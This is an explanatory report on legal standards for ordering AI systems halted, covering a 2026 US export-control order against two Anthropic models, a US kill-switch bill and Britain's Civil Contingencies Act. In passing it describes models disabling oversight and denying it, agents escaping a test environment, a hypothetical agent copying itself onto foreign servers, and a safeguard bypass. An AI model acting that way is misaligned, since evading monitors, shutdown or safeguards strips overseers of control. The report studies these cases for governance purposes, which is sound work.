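# Statutory emergency definitions and standards of proof for ordering AI systems halted

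## What does a law have to settle before an AI system can be ordered to stop?

A halt order is a binding government instruction to suspend, restrict, withdraw or shut down an AI system or the facility that runs it. Officials can issue one only if a law gives them the power, and every such law sets conditions on what must have happened, who must believe it and on what evidence. Some of these laws are older than modern AI and deal with floods, wars or trade. Others are bills from 2026 aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators usually define by the computing power or money used to train them.

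The conditions for ordering a halt became a practical matter in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two commercial models from all its customers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis plausible but called the order "standardless". Rozenshtein argued that Congress would have to write proper standards and a defined process if the federal government wanted to switch models on and off.

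Few existing laws set binding requirements for stopping an AI system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found seven that did, none of which fully settled how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked a person with legal authority to act, while cases involving physical or autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them. Machine coding of an incident database gives rough percentages at best, but the split usefully separates legal authority from technical ability, both of which a halt requires.

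### The elements of a halt power

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* is a good example because its drafters spelled out nearly every element. The table compares it with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill that has not become law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, as Lieu announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

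| Element | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (in force) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism threatening serious damage to security | A "covered incident": sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Nearness | Has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Has occurred |
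| Link to AI | None needed | Every incident involves a covered AI system; for deaths and losses, its conduct must be the cause |
| Decision-maker | The monarch by Order in Council, or a senior minister if waiting for that would cause serious delay | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Certainty | The decision-maker is "satisfied" | The Secretary "determines" |
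| Measures | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, if appropriate and in due proportion | Proportionate action, such as stopping the model, cutting off users or full shutdown |
| Duration | 30 days, with new regulations possible | No limit in the text |
| Review | Both Houses of Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts can hear challenges | The Secretary reconsiders on request; a federal appeals court can then review the order |

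The bill and the Act differ less than they seem to on how near harm must be. The bill applies only after an incident and the Act does not, but a covered incident includes an AI system hiding an action from its monitors, which may hurt nobody. Drafters can therefore write a law that applies only after an incident and still let officials act before any damage. Early action has a practical purpose. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found that developers' own safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which such an incident should start an emergency response.

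The harm that would justify an order is hard to define. "Loss of control" usually means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's instructions and they cannot reliably stop it, but definitions vary widely. The definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers only systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition covers any system that pursues, outside testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that strays from its task on a server an engineer could unplug in a minute would meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the report's. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared such definitions, warn that the disagreement could lead officials to raise false alarms over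 minor deviations and to miss early signs of serious ones.

A law has to settle whether the government must show that an AI system caused the emergency. Under the British Act, a minister need only show that the measure would help to prevent, control or mitigate some part of the emergency. But to use a power aimed at one company's system, somebody has to identify that system. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, a government could not have addressed an order to the right developer.

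### Trigger, standard of proof and standard of review

The trigger is the facts that a law requires before anyone may order an AI system to stop. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that those facts exist. The standard of review is how closely a court examines the decision afterwards.

Suppose a statute lets a minister halt any AI system that has cut off a public water supply. The trigger is the loss of water through the system's conduct. The standard of proof determines whether the minister may act on a well-founded suspicion or must think it more likely than not that the system did it. If the developer then sues, the standard of review determines whether the judge asks only if a sensible minister could have reached that view on the material available, or weighs the evidence afresh.

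Much of the confusion arises because words about probability can appear in both the trigger and the standard of proof, as they do in an amendment that a British MP proposed in 2026. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the amendment would let the government order a shutdown if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a system was compromised and "likely" to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is the standard of proof. It requires an honest belief based on objective evidence, and is usually a lower standard than "more likely than not". "Likely" is part of the trigger because it describes how probable the future harm must be.

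Suppose officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that a system is compromised, and a 90 per cent chance that it would cause the disruption if it were. The overall chance of disruption from that cause is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. Officials could well have reasonable grounds to believe that the system is compromised and, if so, likely to do harm. But if the law required them to find that disruption was more likely than not overall, they would have to wait for better evidence.

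Strict judicial review does not make up for a low standard of proof, because a judge who reads every log file in a reasonable-grounds case is still only looking for reasonable grounds. Deferential review can also weaken a high standard, because nobody checks whether the official was as sure as the law required. The AI Kill Switch Act does not state how much certainty "determines" requires. It also sends disputes to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit without a standard of review, so judges would have to take one from general administrative law.

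An AI system may also interfere with the evidence, a problem older emergency law never had to face. Perez points to experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned. The scenarios were artificial and the models often suspected a test, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Still, a law that relies on a system's own records as proof needs an independent way to check them.

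### Where the power can come from

General emergency statutes describe harms and leave the cause open. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, covers disruption to money, food, water, energy, communications, transport and health services, among other things. A government can therefore use it to deal with a technology that no legislator foresaw, but only if the threatened damage is serious and the need for new rules is urgent. The United States has several broad statutes and regulations that predate frontier AI. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were particularly promising for federal oversight, but concluded that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

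Sector regulators already license or inspect an activity, and they can stop one type of machine without declaring a national emergency, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it grounded two Boeing 737 models in March 2019. An aviation or health regulator may be able to stop an AI system that is part of an aircraft or a medical device. But its authority comes from the regulated activity and does not extend to every other use of the same AI model.

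AI-specific laws apply to the system itself. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez observes that this requirement includes no rule on who may order the button's use or on what evidence. The Act's powers for regulators are in other articles. South Korea provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when an agency requests it. Perez found no AI-specific instrument in force in the United States that authorizes halting a system already running.

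### What there is to stop

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Ordinary customers of a commercial model never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to a copy on the developer's or a cloud company's servers.

The mildest orders restrict that access. A government could order a developer to close particular accounts, limit a model to vetted users or block one kind of request. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends taking steps like these before any general shutdown. For instance, a developer could add safeguards around writing software exploits while it repairs a flaw.

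A wider order stops inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions. An agent is a model connected to tools such as email or a command line. The model only produces output, and a separate program carries it out, so an order can also target that program. Perez argues that revoking the program's passwords and digital keys will halt the action whatever the model writes.

Stopping a training run prevents a new model from being finished but leaves every existing model in service, so it cannot halt a dangerous system that already exists. For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference.

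An order to stop can also apply to the infrastructure a model runs on. Closing a data centre stops everything running there, including the work of unrelated customers. Computer Weekly described the power in the British amendment as covering data centres and computer systems. Network shutdowns do wider damage. Gruetzemacher places them in the middle of three classes of response to a hostile system, and reserves cuts to power and production for the gravest class, in which a government would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

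Copies of the weights weaken all of these measures. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that remains inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down one that has spread across personal computers. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to restart when officials relax the restrictions. Even after a successful halt, a usable copy may remain, because the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer under an order to preserve the weights, which also keeps evidence for investigators.

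National borders add to the difficulty. In September 2026 the British government rejected a kill switch. It argued, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that a purely British block would achieve little while companies abroad could still build or offer the same models. That argument is strong when foreign companies serve the model from abroad, but much weaker when the dangerous copy is in Britain.

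### The copied-agent example

In this invented case, a developer reports to the authorities that one of its agents appears to have copied itself, against instructions, onto rented servers in a British data centre. The developer serves the same model from the United States to its customers, and hospitals in the European Union use it to schedule patients. The evidence comes in three stages.

- **Stage A:** the developer's logs show outbound transfers that nobody can explain.
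- **Stage B:** investigators confirm that a copy is running on the British servers. It has done no harm.
- **Stage C:** a water utility suffers a disruption, and the copy appears to be the cause.

At stage A, a thief or a faulty backup job could have left the same traces as an escaping agent, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. At stage B, officials know that the copy exists but know little about what it will do next. By stage C, harm has occurred, but a law with a strict causal test would still require proof that the copy caused it, and other copies may exist by then.

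Officials also have to choose whom to order. The company that owns the British servers could cut off the known copy without disrupting service to the hospitals. Ordering the developer to withdraw its model would end service to the hospitals and the American customers but leave the copy in Britain running.

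## What happened when the United States ordered two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strict safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and within hours nobody could use either model.

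Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but Lutnick did not tell the company to switch anything off. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed in service.

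### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute concerned a way researchers at Amazon had found to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or pull the model. He described export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety, and he considered the flaw grave enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign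 military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could find unaided. Before the launch, it said, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities in general. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had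 approved the release. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model immune to every bypass, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Both sides therefore accepted that the bypass existed but disagreed about how much it added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic later found that several less capable models identified the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, and that every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. The company had an interest in that result. But it also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily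 strong. Kessler had said that Commerce assesses such risks at the same centre.

The government had reason to worry, though. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Officials who had just learned of one way around those safeguards could reasonably have wondered how many others there were. Whether that worry met a legal test depends on which test Lutnick invoked.

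### The provisions behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is Commerce's main authority over exports of civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

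An "is informed" letter is a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually by naming specific customers.

Because these letters are secret, the first commentators had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed to Commerce's power over activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick instead cited section 744.22(b) of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the 2018 Act. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced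 AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes both provisions. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used its power under section 4817(b)(1).

Section 744.22(b) sets a low threshold. BIS needs to find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item for, or divert it to, a military-intelligence purpose or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The section doesn't require that anyone has already done so, and "unacceptable" sets no minimum probability, so a small chance of a very bad outcome could be enough. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Commerce could answer that an intelligence officer can open an account from almost anywhere. That explains the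 order's coverage of users in third countries better than its coverage of Anthropic's own staff.

Section 4817 requires more. Under the text on FindLaw, the President must first lead a process across several departments to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security". Those taking part must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development at home and whether controls would work. The process must also include public notice and comment. Paragraph (b)(1) applies only after that process. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". The natural reading is that the Secretary can impose an interim control without first writing a full regulation, but only on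 technology the government has already identified.

Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not require the sign-off that BIS seeks from the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications. That is a reasonable answer under section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company itself, but a weak one under section 4817, which requires the other departments to help identify the technology before it can be controlled.

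Lutnick disclosed almost no evidence for either finding. In the letter, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, mention the bypass or specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Outsiders could learn from the letter what the trigger was, but could not judge whether the facts met it.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

Even a well-supported finding of risk would have justified controls only on exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything to its customers. Fable 5's users receive its answers, but its weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

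BIS's past positions mostly support the view that this is a service. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

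One of Commerce's two possible replies relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so access might let a foreign user copy much of what makes the model valuable. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations expressly exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not count as a release, it is hard to count distillation as one.

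The other reply is that the model's answers can themselves be technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives any answer that meets this definition. This is the better argument, but it would support a control only on dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

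Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", since it required a licence only for exports and transfers of the models. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept its customers online and restricted only the foreign employees who handled the weights. Few companies would have risked relying on this reading with criminal penalties threatened and ninety minutes to decide. Commerce evidently did mean to control access, because a second letter two weeks later allowed "certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

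### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. In the second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained fully restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

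Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Lutnick recorded in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report any malicious activity to the government.

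In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. It had already trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

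The filter dealt with the flaw that had set off the dispute. The promise about future models is harder to connect with the risk that a foreign intelligence service would obtain these two models. It suggests that Commerce was also using the licence requirement to press for wider cooperation.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm is not neutral, since it represented a customer that had sued over the order, but it is right that these were missing. Anthropic knew what had satisfied Lutnick in June, but had not been told what would bring the controls back.

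### The lawsuit, Congress and the critics

That customer was Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to strike down the order as beyond Commerce's statutory authority. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". Section 4817 bars Commerce from controlling technology that another statute protects as such materials. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether remote access is an export, or how closely a court should examine a finding of "unacceptable risk".

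On 18 June, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts supported the finding, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the identification process under section 4817, whether Anthropic had been able to try to fix the problem first, what criteria would govern lifting the order, and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

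Critics from both parties complained that Commerce was acting case by case through private letters instead of writing public rules. In testimony in July, Kessler expected more rules on frontier model releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". As an interim measure, Kessler pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When a member asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal", which makes the scheme look much less voluntary.

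Some evidence supports the charge that the government singled out Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the order came a few months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. OpenAI also came under pressure and limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, but it did so at the government's request, whereas Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

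### The copied agent under export law

The copied-agent example involves a much clearer export than Fable 5 did, because the weights went from the United States to a server in Britain. The case for using section 744.22(b) is strongest at stage A, even though the evidence is thinnest then, because theft by a foreign intelligence service could still explain the transfers. At stage B, investigators find a stray copy of the agent and no foreign service behind it, so the feared diversion becomes harder to show. The water failure at stage C is by far the worst of the three events, but it hardly bears on the trigger, because the provision concerns who might obtain the technology and for what purpose.

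A licence requirement is also a poor remedy here, because it restricts where people can send a model. It could stop the developer from exporting more copies and might require the British hosting company to get permission before passing its copy on, but it would not oblige anyone to shut that copy down. If Commerce again treated remote access as an export, the requirement would also cut off the hospitals in the European Union.

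## Could Britain use the Civil Contingencies Act against an AI system?

Ministers could probably have used Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* to shut down the agent's copy in the British data centre, which US export law could not have done. Part 2 lets them write temporary law in an emergency and sets few limits on what that law may contain. But no government has ever used it, so no court has had to decide whether emergency regulations met its conditions. Some of its terms are also hard to apply to software.

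### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. It may arise inside or outside the United Kingdom. An AI system would most likely qualify by threatening human welfare. An event meets that test only if it involves, causes or could cause at least one of these harms: death, illness or injury, homelessness, property damage, or disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to a communication system, to transport or to health services.

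A harm listed in the Act must also amount to serious damage to human welfare, which property damage from a burst pipe would not. Geographic scale probably matters too. Part 1, which deals with local planning, covers threats to "a place in the United Kingdom", whereas Part 2, which covers emergency regulations, refers to the whole country, one of its four nations or a region. This difference suggests that trouble in a single town would not normally justify emergency regulations.

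It is less clear how likely the damage must be. The situation need only be one that "may cause" a listed harm, and a small chance would satisfy that. But it must also threaten serious damage, which seems to require more than a bare possibility, because otherwise every powerful AI model would be a permanent emergency. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a copied agent will disrupt hospitals across a region. That would meet the "may cause" test, but it might not amount to a threat of serious damage. It probably should count as a threat, since a dam with a one-in-ten chance of bursting above a city surely would, but nothing in the Act settles the point.

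The Act does not define a "system of communication" either. A telephone network or an email service fits the ordinary meaning. A cloud service that runs payroll software or an AI model probably does not, because it mainly computes, even though customers reach it over the internet. This matters less when a computer service fails, because the failure usually stops something else. If card payments, hospital appointments or trains stop, the disruption falls under money, health or transport. The definition is more likely to miss an AI system that steals data, acquires computing power or hides from its operators while every listed service keeps running.

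The Secretary of State can extend the list to cover disruption of another "supply, system, facility or service" if both Houses of Parliament first approve a draft order. A government could use this power to add cloud computing before a crisis, but not to add loss of control itself, because an AI agent can escape its operators' control without disrupting any service.

The security part of the Act's definition of an emergency would rarely apply to an AI system, because it covers only war and terrorism. The Act uses the Terrorism Act 2000's definition of terrorism, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the theft alone would probably not be an emergency in Britain, although it would be the strongest case for control under US export rules.

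### When ministers may make regulations

Section 21 requires that the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. Part 1 of the Act requires local bodies to plan for an emergency that is "likely to occur". The use of "about to occur" in Part 2 instead suggests that the emergency must be close in time, so a forecast that agents will become dangerous within two years would not be enough. But the emergency is the situation that threatens damage, and the damage may come later. If a dangerous copy of an AI system is already running, an emergency may be "occurring" even though nobody has been hurt. The argument would then be much more about whether the copy threatens serious damage than about timing.

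New provision must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency, and the need for it must be urgent. Ministers can meet the necessity test even when other legislation exists, if relying on it would risk serious delay, if they cannot safely take the time to find out whether it applies, or if it "might be insufficiently effective". This test is generous, particularly for AI, because few lawyers could say at short notice which existing power covers an escaped agent. But regulations are hard to justify if ministers need no legal power at all, for example because the company that owns the server will switch it off when an official asks.

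The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury can make them instead. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, is only a Minister of State, so he could not make them.

Whoever makes the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions are met. This standard of proof has no set percentage. It concerns the minister's own conclusion, but a sincere belief is not enough. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an Education Secretary could intervene only if "satisfied" that a local authority was behaving unreasonably. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. It held that evaluating the facts was the minister's job, but that a court could ask whether those facts existed and whether the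 minister had taken them into account and applied the right test. A judge would probably take the same approach to emergency regulations, and might well defer to technical advice about an AI model but not to an unsupported guess.

The minister must also preface the regulations with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the legal conditions are met. That is more than Lutnick gave Anthropic in June 2026. But the minister would not have to publish evidence, such as log files.

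### What the regulations could do

Regulations may contain anything that an Act of Parliament could, if the minister is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The Act's examples include confiscating or destroying property, with or without compensation, prohibiting specified activities, suspending other legislation and letting officials give orders, including spoken ones. Ministers could therefore seize a hosting company's servers, order it to cut off a customer or forbid anyone in Britain to run a particular model. They could also require other data centres to search for copies of the model.

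Emergency regulations may not impose military service, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 of the 2004 Act or the Human Rights Act 1998. They may create only minor offences, with a maximum of three months in prison. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights, because the 2004 Act classes them as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act. The minister must also consider the need to keep the courts able to hear challenges.

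Every measure must also be in "due proportion" to the aspect or effect of the emergency that it addresses. A minister could easily defend cutting off one rented server, but would need evidence that this had failed or would come too late before closing the whole data centre.

Some of the Act's requirements seem designed for floods and epidemics. Ministers must appoint a coordinator for each English region, and for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, wherever the emergency regulations apply, even if their only purpose is to disconnect one machine. Ministers must also consult any devolved administration the regulations affect, although they can skip this when time is short.

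Emergency regulations made under the Act soon need Parliament's approval. If a minister made regulations on 1 March and laid them before Parliament on 2 March, they would lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses had approved them, and at the end of 30 March even with approval. Both Houses together can also amend or cancel them. A long recess does not postpone the vote, because Parliament must be recalled within five days.

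When the regulations lapse after 30 days, ministers can make new ones, but they must meet all the conditions again. Anything already done under the old regulations stands, so a deleted copy stays deleted. A ban on running the model would end with the regulations, however, which is a problem if dormant copies remain on other machines.

### The copied agent under the Act

| Condition | Stage A: unexplained transfers | Stage B: copy running, no harm yet | Stage C: water supply disrupted |
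|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens serious damage | Doubtful | Depends on what the copy can do and reach | Yes, if the disruption is serious and widespread |
| Has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur | Hard to show | Occurring, if the copy is a threat | Met |
| Provision is necessary | Hard to show before anyone has investigated | Only if the server's owner cannot or will not act | Likely, if the copy is still running or others may exist |
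| Existing law too slow or too weak | Hard to show while officials can simply ask for information | Plausible, since the older powers are untested on escaped agents | Plausible |
| Need is urgent | Arguable | Yes, while the copy can reach the internet | Yes |
| Due proportion | Little beyond finding the facts | Disconnecting the known copy | Wider searches and shutdowns |

At stage A, the logs may have an innocent explanation, but whether a threat is arguable could depend on the model's known abilities. If testers had already shown that the model could break into utilities unaided, an unexplained transfer of its weights would be alarming enough to support the argument. The same transfer would not be enough if the model mostly scheduled patients.

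Lawyers would disagree most about Stage B, because officials have to predict what the copy will do. They would want test results from the same model, a record of what the copy had tried to reach and an opinion from someone other than the developer. The case for regulations would weaken sharply if the hosting company isolated the server, because the need would no longer be urgent.

By stage C, a listed harm has occurred, and an emergency can exist without proof that the copy caused it. But before shutting down the copy, a minister must be satisfied that doing so is appropriate for controlling the emergency, which it would not be if the water supply had failed because of a broken pump. Strong evidence that the copy was responsible should be enough, even if it falls short of the criminal standard of proof.

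None of the stages justifies ordering the developer to withdraw the model worldwide, because the copy in Britain would keep running even if the developer complied. British ministers would also struggle to enforce such an order against an American company.

### Why no government has used Part 2

The government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 in the Covid-19 pandemic, although the disease plainly threatened lives. In March 2020 it instead took a separate Coronavirus Bill through Parliament in six days and imposed the English lockdown under public health legislation from 1984. It explained that it had known about the virus for long enough to legislate in the ordinary way, so a court might find that the conditions of the 2004 Act were not met. This was a cautious reading, because section 21 compares emergency regulations with existing legislation and does not mention a new Act that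 Parliament might have time to pass. Still, a minister about to confine millions of people to their homes has good reason to avoid relying on a power that a court might rule unavailable.

The alternatives also subjected ministers to less scrutiny. Lockdown regulations could stay in force for at least 28 days without Parliament's approval, compared with seven under the 2004 Act, and the Coronavirus Act could last two years. Critics suspected that ministers preferred it that way.

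An escaped agent would leave much less time than Covid-19 did. Someone with a fast connection can copy a model's weights in hours, so six days would be too slow and urgency would be easier to show. But the government has publicly said that it foresees the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the risk of serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions was growing. A company challenging emergency regulations a year later could argue that ministers had foreseen the problem and should have passed a law. The government could fairly reply that it had foreseen a type of accident, not this particular one, though its own caution over Covid-19 would make that reply harder to give.

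The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), which covers the whole Act, describes the powers in Part 2 as "a last resort" for the most serious emergencies. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Dame Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, counted the Act among the post-Cold War "peace dividend" arrangements that the government was rethinking.

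### Does Britain already have an off switch?

Some MPs think Britain has no emergency shutdown power. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the 2026 amendment on "last-resort" shutdown powers, told fellow MPs that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangered people, the economy or national infrastructure (Sobel, 2026, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*). Peers also called for emergency shutdown powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

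The wording of the 2004 Act gives real support to the opposing view that the Act already suffices. A Secretary of State who was satisfied that a data centre was being used to attack hospitals could make regulations the same day and order it to close. Sobel is right that no ready-made shutdown mechanism exists, but ministers could create one at short notice if the emergency were grave enough.

The government has not relied on this argument. In September it objected that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*), which applies equally to a shutdown ordered under the 2004 Act. Narayan did not mention the Act in October, when he said that plans for responding to agents that cause serious harm were still being developed.

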